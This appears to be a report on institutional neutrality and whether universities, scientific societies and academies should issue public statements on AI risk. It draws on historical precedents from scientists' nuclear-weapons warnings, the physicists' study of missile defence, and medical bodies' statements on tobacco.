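# Institutional neutrality and public statements on AI risk by universities and scientific societies

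## What institutional neutrality means and who can speak for science

Institutional neutrality is the norm that a university takes no position on contested political or social questions, so that its professors and students are free to take their own. Scientific societies and national academies work under looser norms, and since 1945 several have issued public statements on nuclear weapons, tobacco, genetic engineering and climate change. They must now decide whether to do the same for artificial intelligence. On 16 September 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026), 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, signed an open letter to its president, the geneticist Paul Nurse, urging the society to declare an AI "emergency". Whether an academy should do so depends partly on what it is for and who may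 commit it to a view, and partly on what happened when comparable bodies spoke out or kept quiet about earlier dangers.

In this report, "AI risk" means severe and widespread harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and human extinction. The term excludes scientists' other complaints about AI, such as unreliable results and copying without credit. Warnings of AI risk have become common. O'Brien (2025) reported an October 2025 letter in which computer scientists, economists, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry called for a ban on "superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. In March 2026 another group asked the United Nations for a special session on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), which the group regards as an existential risk to civilisation (Club of Rome, *Global thought leaders call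 for emergency UN General Assembly session*, 2026). Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, wrote of a technology that no one can control and that "could extinguish humanity".

### Neutrality and restraint

*Institutional Neutrality and the Kalven Report*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, defines neutrality as the idea that colleges should not, as institutions, take positions on social and political issues, and should leave them to students and faculty. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, explains that the norm covers the central administration and units such as departments and research centres. Professors and students can still speak freely, alone or through voluntary associations. So a letter from forty professors does not violate a neutrality policy, but the same text issued as a department's official view would. Presidents are a harder case because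 the norm binds them as office-holders, but they also have private opinions. FIRE warns that listeners will attribute a leader's words to the institution, especially when the leader sends them through official channels.

In *On Institutional Neutrality* (2025), the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) found no single definition of neutrality. University administrators and their critics have applied the term to bans on departmental statements, refusals to sell investments on political grounds, and even limits on campus protest. These are separate policies with different effects, and a statement on AI risk involves only speech in the institution's name.

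Institutional restraint is a weaker norm than neutrality, under which the institution speaks rarely and only on matters close to its work. In early 2024, the president of the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts adopted this approach, announcing that the college would stop commenting on matters "not directly connected to our work and identity as an academic institution". *Adopt a Policy of Institutional Neutrality*, by the American Council of Trustees and Alumni, which campaigns for neutrality, nonetheless includes Holy Cross alongside Dartmouth College, whose neutrality policy uses the phrase "restraint at the institutional level". A policy's label is therefore a poor guide to what the policy permits.

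Even strict neutrality has a mission exception, which allows a university to speak when someone threatens its mission or free inquiry. The University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967), the text that advocates of neutrality usually cite, makes such speech an obligation.

### Academic freedom and the 1915 Declaration

Academic freedom is a right of individuals. Its classic American statement is the AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*. A committee of professors wrote it in the association's first year, while complaints about dismissals were coming in from across the country. The committee divided academic freedom into freedom of inquiry and research, freedom of teaching, and freedom of speech and action outside the university. Speech outside the university was especially contentious and had played some part in all five cases the association had recently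 investigated.

The committee reasoned that if a church or a manufacturer founds a college to spread a doctrine, its trustees may require the staff to teach it, provided they do so openly. An ordinary university asks the public for money and support, so its trustees hold it in trust for the public and have "no moral right to bind the reason or the conscience of any professor". The committee compared professors to federal judges. A president appoints judges but does not control their rulings, and nobody assumes that the president agrees with all of them. Likewise, the committee argued, the board may not dictate to professors, and the public should not blame the board for what they say.

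Neutrality grew out of the second half of that bargain. William Rainey Harper, president of the University of Chicago, had already said in 1901 that the university was no "disputant on either side of any public question" and that professors spoke only for themselves. The AAUP now interprets this as a political tactic that shielded reform-minded professors from the businessmen and politicians who wanted them removed.

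The extent of the Declaration's own commitment to neutrality is open to dispute. Peter Wood's *The Illusion of Institutional Neutrality* (2024) traces the doctrine to Arthur Lovejoy, the Declaration's main author, but concedes that the Declaration never uses the word. (Wood writes for the National Association of Scholars, a group critical of the doctrine and unconnected with the National Academy of Sciences.) Wood argues that in 1869 Harvard's president Charles Eliot expected professors to be neutral, and that the Declaration moved this duty to the administration. This slightly overstates what the Declaration did. The committee did write of a "non-partisan institution of learning" and wanted universities kept out of party fights, but its prohibitions apply to boards that restrict or dismiss professors. A university could arguably publish an opinion without breaking any of them, as long as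 its staff remained free to attack that opinion.

The committee argued in the Declaration that the public may heed scientists' advice if it believes the advice is disinterested, but is very unlikely to if it suspects that donors or trustees are behind it. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society in 2026 evidently had the same worry. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states near the top that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies.

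FIRE and the AAUP disagree about whether academic freedom requires institutional neutrality. FIRE holds that an official position discourages dissent, because staff and students fear discipline or ostracism, and staff without permanent posts fear for their contracts. The AAUP denies that official positions necessarily have this effect. It calls neutrality neither necessary for academic freedom nor incompatible with it, and agrees with the legal scholar Robert Post that the effect of a statement on dissent is an empirical question. On the evidence the two groups offer, the AAUP's position is stronger. FIRE points to the many people whom colleges have investigated for lawful speech. These investigations give dissenters good reason to be nervous, but FIRE does not show that official statements caused them. Neither group offers measurements of how statements affect dissent.

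Value-free science is a separate idea, that moral and political values should not influence how scientists reason from evidence to conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* recounts how philosophers have repeatedly questioned whether scientists can attain such objectivity and whether they should want to. A university can stay neutral whichever side of that debate is right. The distinction behind the ideal is still useful, because a finding and a decision about what to do with it call for different kinds of judgement. A trial can establish that a vaccine works without settling whether a government should make it compulsory. Likewise, how likely people are to lose control of an AI system is a factual question, though a very uncertain one, while whether to halt its development also depends on how much weight one gives to the benefits that would be lost.

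### Universities, societies and academies

The three kinds of institution differ in ways that bear on whether they should speak at all.

| | University | Scientific society | National academy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Employed staff and enrolled students | People in a discipline who choose to join | Scientists whom existing members elect |
| Main funding | Fees, public money, gifts | Dues, conferences, journals | Endowments, gifts, government grants and contracts |
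| Purpose | Research and teaching | Serving a discipline and the people in it | Recognising excellence and advising government |
| Who speaks in its name | Governing board and president | Elected council or board, sometimes a vote of members | Council and president |

Some scientific societies are so large that no statement could express what all their members think. The American Psychological Association has 173,000 members and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has more than 120,000, according to Scientific American's *Science Organizations Should Protest Loudly against Trump Cuts*. The case for letting societies speak anyway is that people join them freely.

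Two political scientists debated whether scholarly associations should take political positions in 2024, after 450 colleagues had petitioned the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR) to condemn Israel's killing of civilians in Palestine and its executive committee had declined. Hana Kubátová, a member of that committee, defended the decision in *Scholarly societies and political crises* (2024), arguing that expertise belongs to individual scholars, that a statement on one crisis invites a charge of double standards over the next, and that a paragraph or two cannot do justice to a hard subject. Adam Standring, who had helped draft the petition, replied in *‘The case for neutrality as academic freedom’: a response* that Kubátová had treated scholarly associations like universities. He argued that universities employ academics, while academics join an association as they might join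 a trade union, without expecting to agree with everything it does. Standring also pointed out that the ECPR had condemned Russia and other governments before.

Standring is right that a society cannot sack anyone, which removes the strongest reason for neutrality, but other reasons remain. In a small field, one society may run both the main conference and the main journal, which makes it hard for members to resign. Kubátová's fear that official positions could influence hiring also applies regardless of who the employer is.

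Most American societies do not try to stay neutral on public issues. Inside Higher Ed reported on a 2024 study by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that 80 of the 99 academic associations it examined had issued an official statement on at least one of five subjects: race, immigration, climate change, the war in Ukraine and the Israel-Hamas war. Natural scientists' associations spoke at least as often as those in the humanities.

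A national academy speaks for far fewer people than a society that exists to serve its members, but it claims more authority. The Royal Society's *The Fellowship* describes the academy as a "self-governing Fellowship". In a speech quoted in *The Musk-shaped holes in the Anniversary Day Address* (Curry, 2026), Nurse based its authority on its independence and the quality of its fellows. Ministers have more reason to listen to such a body than to a membership society. An academy also has more to lose if it is wrong, or if people see it as one more campaign group.

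In all three kinds of institution, it matters who is speaking. The UK's four national academies spoke as institutions when they jointly welcomed the progress made at the AI Safety Summit, in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. Nurse spoke as a leader when he criticised people who put ideology ahead of evidence, in press interviews that the Royal Society publicised in *New President speaks out on challenges to science* (2025). The 42 signatories of September 2026 spoke as a group of members. An open letter binds only the people who sign it, whereas the governing body adopts a position statement and issues it in the institution's name. After Donald Trump returned to the White House in 2025, a commentary in Scientific American argued that members' letters of the kind written in 2016 and 2018 were no longer enough, and that the US National Academy of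 Sciences "must now speak as an institution".

### From hosting a debate to binding rules

An institution that decides to do something about a public danger can choose among several forms of speech, which run from weak to strong:

1. Hosting a debate. The Royal Society held a two-day US-UK forum on science and AI in June 2024, which the National Academy of Sciences' *Science in the age of AI* (2025) summarises.
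2. Assessment, in which an appointed panel weighs the evidence, usually with outside review. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has published such reports since 1990.
3. Warning. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration, whose signatories, as the Oxford Mathematical Institute reported, drew attention to the threats that AI poses to mathematical research.
4. Policy recommendation, which tells governments or companies what to do. The same declaration includes a call for much more public oversight of the AI industry, according to The Next Web.
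5. Rules that bind members' own research. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by splicing together DNA from different organisms, and they did.

Value judgements first become important in a warning, because someone has to decide how much danger is too much. A recommendation needs more of them, since it trades one group's interests against another's. Binding rules belong at the top for a different reason, which is that they are hard to dismiss as empty talk when the scientists who announce them also bear the burden of following them. The Leiden Declaration shows that one text can do several of these things at once.

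A declaration of emergency is difficult to classify because it is worded as a warning but also implies a call for action. Standring, writing about war, observed that calling a series of events a crisis is already a political act because it demands urgent intervention, and the same applies to AI. An academy that declared an emergency and then recommended nothing would soon have to explain why.

### What a statement changed and what it cost

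Two questions apply to every case from the nuclear age onward, and neither is easy to answer. The first is what the statement changed. The second is how much trust people lost in the institution, or in science generally, because the institution took a position.

It is hard to measure how a statement affects public trust because we can't observe what would have happened without it. Researchers could compare bodies that made statements with bodies that stayed silent, but in the American sample only 19 of the 99 associations had said nothing on any of the five subjects. Those 19 presumably had reasons for staying silent, and may differ from the rest in ways that affect public trust regardless of any statement.

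The possible causes of a policy change also tend to occur together. In the same week as the mathematicians' letter, King Charles III called in the heads of several technology companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to discuss how people can stay in charge of AI, and warned them of "existential dangers" (Gioino, 2026, *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players*). If the Royal Society had declared an emergency that Friday and the government had announced new AI rules in October, it would be hard to tell how much of the credit belonged to the society. Minutes and speeches sometimes settle such a question, when an official cites a statement as a reason for acting, and dates can at least rule out influence. Without such evidence, it is easy to give statements too much credit, because institutions often speak when opinion is already moving their way.

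Trust is even harder to measure, because pollsters rarely ask about a particular society before and after it speaks. Many surveys ask about "scientists" in general, and a loss of trust in one society would barely affect the results. Complaints are much easier to find than measurements. Frederick Hess and Jay Greene, who wrote the American Enterprise Institute study, want universities to stop paying for staff memberships in academic associations, and Inside Higher Ed quotes another critic who calls the statements a "widespread betrayal of public trust". These complaints are good evidence that statements give opponents an argument for cutting off money, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone who used to trust the associations has stopped.

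An institution can also lose trust for reasons unrelated to its statements. Curry quoted Nurse's speech to object that the conduct of Elon Musk, a fellow of the Royal Society, contradicts the society's claims about itself. Silence may also harm an institution, as the writer in Scientific American implied when urging scientists to demand answers from professional societies that would not defend research against political attack. This harm is the hardest to measure because silence, unlike a statement, usually has no date.

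## Nuclear weapons: scientists' warnings and society studies, 1945 to 1990

With nuclear weapons, scientists for the first time spent many years warning people about something they had built themselves. The earliest warnings were secret and went to a government that had already made up its mind. In the 1980s thousands of academics signed public pledges, and the main society of American physicists published a 424-page technical study of a presidential programme.

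### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the US Secretary of War on atomic policy, concluded that the US should use the atomic bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton reported this conclusion to the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb. Seven scientists there formed a committee under James Franck, which finished a report to the Secretary of War on 11 June (Franck, Hughes et al., 1945).

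*The "Franck Report"* (1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. A bigger stockpile would not protect it either, because a rival who expected to lose an arms race would be tempted to strike first. The remaining option was international control, which depended on trust that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. If no international agreement was possible, it still recommended that the United States delay revealing the bomb, since doing so would immediately start the arms race. The committee guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

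The Interim Committee's own scientific panel, made up of Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, gave the opposite advice on 16 June. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) reported that scientists disagreed, that the panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Franck's committee did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy, and the panel made "no claim to special competence" in it, but both recommended a policy. Their disclaimers did not help the Secretary of War choose between the two recommendations.

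Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction and sat on Franck's committee, then tried to reach the president. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Even if Japan refused, Truman was to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed on 17 July in their own names, not on behalf of the laboratory. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted about 150 votes there on what to do with the weapon, and no option won a majority.

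Truman never saw the petition. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves held it until August, when an assistant to the Secretary of War filed it as secret. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, Oppenheimer had talked Edward Teller out of circulating it by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

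Groves looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard and found none. Less famous signatories had less protection. The museum reports that few of them continued working on weapons after the war, because many could not get security clearance and others no longer wanted to do the work. The archive that holds the petition also contains lists that sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists, infers that officials used them for retaliation. That is plausible, though the lists do not record who acted on them.

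### The atomic scientists' lobby

After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public, and they soon disagreed over the May-Johnson bill. Officials and lawyers working for the War Department had drafted it with the Interim Committee, and on 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission that could include military representatives. Many scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, objected to continued military control and wanted to resume the free exchange of results. According to the government history *The Manhattan Project*, the senior scientists Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings.

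The objectors wrote to Congress, met its members and talked to the press. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that the House Military Affairs Committee, "flooded with scientists' protests", had begun to overhaul the bill. As the bill lost support, Truman stopped backing it, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that put a full-time civilian commission in charge. Groves opposed the substitute because he thought its security provisions were weak and wanted the weapons in military custody. *The Manhattan Project* dates the Senate's approval to 1 June 1946, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act two months later.

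During the campaign the groups at the different sites combined into the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists and had nearly 2,500 members by 1948. The federation's *Our History* describes it as having been "instrumental" in passing McMahon's bill. Lobbyists usually say this about bills that pass, but the order of events and a news magazine's report of the committee's retreat as it happened support the claim. Several legislators also disliked the May-Johnson bill for their own reasons, so the scientists do not deserve all of the credit. Still, they have a better claim to have changed a law than anyone else in this history. They asked Congress to amend a particular bill before it had decided, and they knew firsthand how atomic research was run.

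The scientists did not get everything they wanted. The Act kept severe secrecy rules, and Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington for a local scientists' association, called the final version "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. The scientists spoke through an organisation they had founded for the purpose, so they did not commit any existing society or any colleague who disagreed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History suggests that Szilard's petition "arguably" added to the military's distrust of scientists and so contributed to the investigations of the 1950s. Any such effect would be hard to separate from the general anti-communism of the period.

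### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, a few weeks after news of the first Soviet test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the meeting, and all eight members present advised against it. Six wrote that the United States should never produce such a weapon and that it might become an instrument of genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil "in any light" and wanted the president to invite other nations to join in renouncing it. The committee also had technical doubts, because nobody yet had a working design. Truman overruled the advice in January 1950, and the United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952.

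The committee had given its advice in secret, as its job required, but Oppenheimer may have been punished for it four years later. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance. Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945, was by then the commission's general manager, and he signed the letter of charges. It listed Oppenheimer's past associations with communists and also his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-man board voted two to one against restoring the clearance, and the commissioners then voted four to one the same way. The commission's majority said it based its decision on his character and associations, not on his opinions about the bomb.

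Many scientists did not believe this. But Rabi, whose language in 1949 had been at least as strong, was chairing the same advisory committee during the hearing, which counts in the commission's favour. Unwelcome advice was therefore not enough by itself to end a career. It gave Oppenheimer's enemies a motive, but they were able to act on it because of his past. The US energy secretary voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, on the grounds that the process had been unfair. No scientific society had endorsed the 1949 advice, and none lost standing because of it. The government could hurt Oppenheimer because he depended on it for access to secrets, as would any adviser with a clearance.

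### Manifesto, conferences and the test-ban petition

The next appeals came from people who had less to lose from the government, or who were willing to accept the loss. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The eleven signatories, nearly all of them eminent scientists, said that they spoke as human beings and not as members of any nation or creed. They asked governments to renounce war as a way of settling disputes, but none did. They also asked scientists to meet and assess the danger, and in July 1957, 22 people from both sides of the Cold War did so in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash Conferences that followed were mostly private. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who signed the manifesto and later became president of Pugwash, had left Los Alamos when it became clear that Germany would not get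 the bomb. His departure was unusual, since few people there asked whether they should carry on, according to CERN Courier.

Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and another of the eleven, sought a large number of signatures instead. In 1957 he began a petition for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear weapons, on the grounds that fallout from each test caused more children to be born with defects. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations the names of 9,235 scientists, and the total eventually reached 11,021 from 49 countries. They signed as individuals. A Senate subcommittee on internal security summoned Pauling twice in 1960 and demanded the names of those who had helped collect the signatures. Pauling refused, saying that they might suffer for it, and the subcommittee did not carry out its threat to have him charged with contempt.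 By then he had given up the chairmanship of Caltech's chemistry division under pressure from his superiors. Caltech had not endorsed the petition, but some of its trustees and donors evidently held it responsible for Pauling, although the AAUP had asked the public in 1915 not to hold universities responsible for what their professors said.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except underground ones. Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize that October. Historians differ over how much credit scientists deserve for the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, argues that public protest, in which scientists were prominent, pushed governments towards a ban. Matthew Evangelista puts more weight on private contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, including those at Pugwash. Diplomatic accounts tend to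 start from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened the American and Soviet leaders into wanting an agreement. The treaty's terms are some evidence of the scientists' influence, because they removed most of the fallout, which Pauling had taught people to fear, and left governments free to go on developing weapons underground. But underground tests were also the hardest to detect, so a dispute over inspections would have led to the same exemption even without a petition.

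### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by building a defence against missiles. His call led to a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. The programme's managers wanted universities to take part. James Ionson, one of the managers, said openly that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to be generous.

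This alarmed people who disagreed about much else. The president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Paul Gray, accused the programme's managers of seeking an implicit endorsement from the institution and said "This university will not be so used", according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. Gray did not condemn SDI or forbid anyone to work on it. The provost, Francis Low, explained that the academic freedom that lets professors take public positions also lets them choose their research, so an SDI grant did not commit MIT. Physics Today also reported that Cornell University required its grant applicants to state in writing that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. The universities had to speak up to stay neutral, because silence would have let others claim their support.

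David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, two young physicists at Cornell, thought no disclaimer would be enough. In June 1985 they began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money, and scientists at the University of Illinois ran the campaign with them. Signers warned that anyone who took the money "would lend their institution's name" to a dubious programme, according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics research departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Staff at government and industrial laboratories could hardly refuse their employers' money, so they instead circulated a letter asking Congress to limit the programme.

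People who sign a pledge of this kind give something up as well as state an opinion. A laser physicist might have been giving up a large grant, though a cosmologist was probably giving up nothing. Signers also faced some risk of reprisal. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate committee that he was not keen to see defence money go to people who spoke out against the department's aims. Other critics objected on principle. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Laboratories, refused to sign a separate statement by the Union of Concerned Scientists because he thought it "more polemic than science" and had not studied the programme.

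The campaigners were right that most physicists disliked the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme, paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents judged SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent and opposed deployment by 62 to 23, but they favoured basic laboratory research on missile defence by 77 to 21. The campaigners' pledge asked physicists to refuse research, so it reflected their views on the weapons better than their views on the research itself. The pledge did not leave the programme short of applicants, since SDI's office for university research had received about three thousand inquiries in 1985. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to SDI's director, replied that the signatories were a small part of the technical community and that very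 little SDI work was basic research.

### The physicists' study of directed-energy weapons

The APS had been cautious about public questions, and during the Vietnam War its members had voted down a proposal to let them pass resolutions on such matters. In November 1983, well before the pledge, its council decided to commission a study of directed-energy weapons rather than take a position. These weapons, lasers and particle beams, were the ones people then expected to be the main means of destroying missiles.

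Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* lists the study's co-chairs as Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on lasers, and Kumar Patel, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Their colleagues included staff of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, the Sandia weapons laboratory and the US Military Academy. The historian Benjamin Wilson (2018) notes that most of the group worked or consulted for organisations that SDI funded, which made the study hard to call fully independent but also hard to dismiss as the work of peace campaigners. The APS turned down an offer to arrange federal money. Physics Today reported that the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation gave $200,000 each and the society paid the rest.

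The government gave the group access to secret data, so George Pake, who chaired a separate review committee, could assure readers that nothing still secret would overturn the main conclusions. In return, SDI officials had to clear the text. In September 1986 the group submitted a report it believed was unclassified, but in December the officials said about half of it was secret. Members rewrote their sections using published sources. In March 1987 they received a version with so many cuts that they rejected it. After more negotiation, they published the report in April with what Pake called "small but significant deletions", mainly about how an enemy could defeat the weapons.

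Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, concluded that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. Some needed far more:

| Type of laser | What developers had achieved | What the panel thought a defence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride (chemical) | Just over 200 kilowatts with acceptable beam quality | At least 100 times as much |
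| Atomic iodine (chemical) | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times better |
| Excimer (pulsed ultraviolet) | About 10 kilojoules in a pulse | At least 100 megajoules, or 10,000 times as much |
| Free-electron, at a wavelength of one micrometre | Peak power of about 1 megawatt | Peak power of at least 100,000 megawatts |

The panel said that there was too little information to tell whether the weapons were possible, and that even in the best case an informed decision would take "a decade or more of intensive research". It declined to discuss cost, arms control or strategy.

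The APS council went further, adopting its own position statement the day after the study came out. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) reprints the statement. The council argued that even a few missiles getting through would kill on an unprecedented scale, and that building prototypes too early risked enormous waste. It urged "no early commitment" to deploying SDI, and added that the programme should not control American security planning or arms negotiations. The council said openly that its statement went beyond the study. In the terms used earlier, the society had followed an assessment with a policy recommendation.

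Critics attacked both, though not equally hard. The SDI office called the chapters "objective" and said it would measure its own progress against them, but it found the conclusions "unduly pessimistic" and out of date. It also complained that the council had not consulted several members of the study group about its statement. Petras Avizonis, a member who worked for the Air Force, told a newspaper that estimating ten years for the research was a "tremendous" overgeneralisation.

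Frederick Seitz, a former president of both the APS and the National Academy of Sciences, chaired SDI's science advisory committee. He told a group of Republican congressmen that the report was full of errors and that the council had abandoned "all pretense" of relying on science. He compared the decline in the society's standards to that of German physics journals under the Nazis. He said that scientific societies serve the nation best when they avoid political positions, and that there are other avenues for political views. Seitz had used one such avenue in December 1986, when he sat on a panel of the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank, that set out options for deploying a first missile defence during the 1990s.

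Lowell Wood and Gregory Canavan, who worked on SDI at the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories, made the technical case. They alleged errors by factors of 10 to 160, all of which made defence look harder than it was. Their main example was a chemical laser that SDI had already tested at several million watts. The body of the report acknowledged this, but the summary mentioned only 200,000. However, the summary's figure was for power at acceptable beam quality, and Wood and Canavan conceded that no single device had yet combined the power, efficiency and beam quality that a weapon required. They estimated that chemical lasers still fell short by a factor of nearly ten. Some of their other objections, such as the claim that the panel had greatly exaggerated the electricity that satellites would need, were harder to answer from the summary alone. Canavan and the co-chairs debated the matter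 that November in *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987).

Holmes (1987), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI*, warned that "the credibility of the APS itself is at risk" and asked the society to withdraw the report, but it did not. Nearly all the recorded complaints came from people who worked for SDI or already supported it, and they do not show that anyone else came to trust physicists less.

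### What moved the missile-defence budget

The study changed the argument about SDI more than the pledge did. Worden could dismiss the signatories as a minority, but the programme's managers had to answer the panel with measurements. Journalists could also quote the panel's estimate of a decade or more. Time's *Star Wars Hollow Promise* quoted it in late 1987 while reporting that Congress had cut the programme's request for the coming year from $5.8 billion to $3.9 billion.

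That cut, about 33 per cent, is weak evidence that the study influenced Congress. Congress had already cut the previous year's request by 35 per cent, from $5.4 billion to $3.5 billion, and the one before by 22 per cent, according to Physics Today's *SDI*, which appeared three months before the study. Forty-nine senators had complained in a letter in May 1986 that spending was outrunning the technology, and the managers had also shelved space-based lasers by then. The cut is no better evidence that the pledge had an effect. Its organisers announced their totals in the same month as the senators' letter, but the senators gave their own reasons, and Congress had been cutting SDI requests since before the pledge existed.

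The panel's subject had also become less important while its members waited for clearance. Pake acknowledged in his covering letter that the SDI office now planned to rely in the short term on rockets that would collide with missiles, and to use beams mostly for telling warheads from decoys. The question being debated in 1987 was whether to deploy those rockets early. Holmes pointed out that the panel had not assessed them, so the council was relying on its own judgement when it advised against early deployment.

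## Tobacco: medical bodies that spoke and one that waited, 1950 to 1998

Doctors could judge the danger of cigarettes by counting deaths, whereas physicists assessing missile defence had to estimate what lasers might one day do. The death counts were alarming by the mid-1950s, but Britain's Royal College of Physicians did not warn the public until 1962, and the American Medical Association did not fully accept the evidence until 1978.

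### The evidence and Fisher's objection

*Medicine and the Public* (Berridge, 2007) reports that lung cancer became six times as common among British men over 45 between 1930 and 1945. To find out why, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill ran a case-control study, matching 649 men with lung cancer to 649 male patients without it. They reported in 1950 that only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others.

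Sick people may misremember their habits, so Doll and Hill also ran a cohort study, in which researchers record people's habits first and then track who falls ill. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* recounts that they questioned 40,701 British doctors. By 1956, the annual lung cancer death rate per thousand male doctors was 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.47 for light smokers and 1.66 for heavy smokers, about 24 times the non-smokers' rate. *The effect of smoking on lung cancer* reports that the rate for smokers as a whole was about 8 times the non-smokers' rate after 20 years and more than 14 times after 40.

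Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of the day and a paid consultant to the tobacco manufacturers, objected that an inherited trait might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. In that case, quitting would not lower their risk of cancer. Fisher pointed out that identical twins were more alike in their smoking than fraternal twins, so genes probably had some influence on the habit.

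In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered Fisher with a calculation. If smoking were harmless and a gene caused the extra cancers, smokers could die of lung cancer at no more than *p/q* times the non-smokers' rate, where *p* and *q* are the shares of smokers and non-smokers who carry the gene. This limit holds however deadly the gene is. To explain a ninefold difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nothing in the twin data suggested a link that strong. The gene also could not easily explain why lung cancer had multiplied within a generation, or why doctors who gave up smoking ran a lower risk than those who carried on. Fisher's objection had been a fair response to the first study, but by 1959 it was very weak.

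### The Royal College changes its mind

In November 1956 Francis Avery Jones, a stomach specialist, asked the Royal College of Physicians to issue a statement on smoking. Its president, Lord Brain, refused. He said that every doctor must already know of Doll and Hill's work, and of advising the public he said, "I doubt very much whether that should be a function of the College".

Robert Platt, who succeeded Brain in 1957, wanted to modernise the profession. George Godber, the government's deputy chief medical officer, was frustrated that his ministry was doing so little about smoking. Godber invited Charles Fletcher, a chest physician and television presenter, to lunch, and they agreed to approach Platt. The idea that the College should speak independently about smoking therefore came partly from a civil servant who could not get the government to do so.

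The College appointed a committee in 1959, which soon decided to write for the public and not just for doctors. The College had also asked it to cover air pollution, but the committee left this out, partly because members thought the topic might distract from the case against smoking. The separate report on pollution did not appear until the 1970s. Before publishing *Smoking and Health* in March 1962, the committee showed it informally to the tobacco manufacturers, who had supplied some of its statistics.

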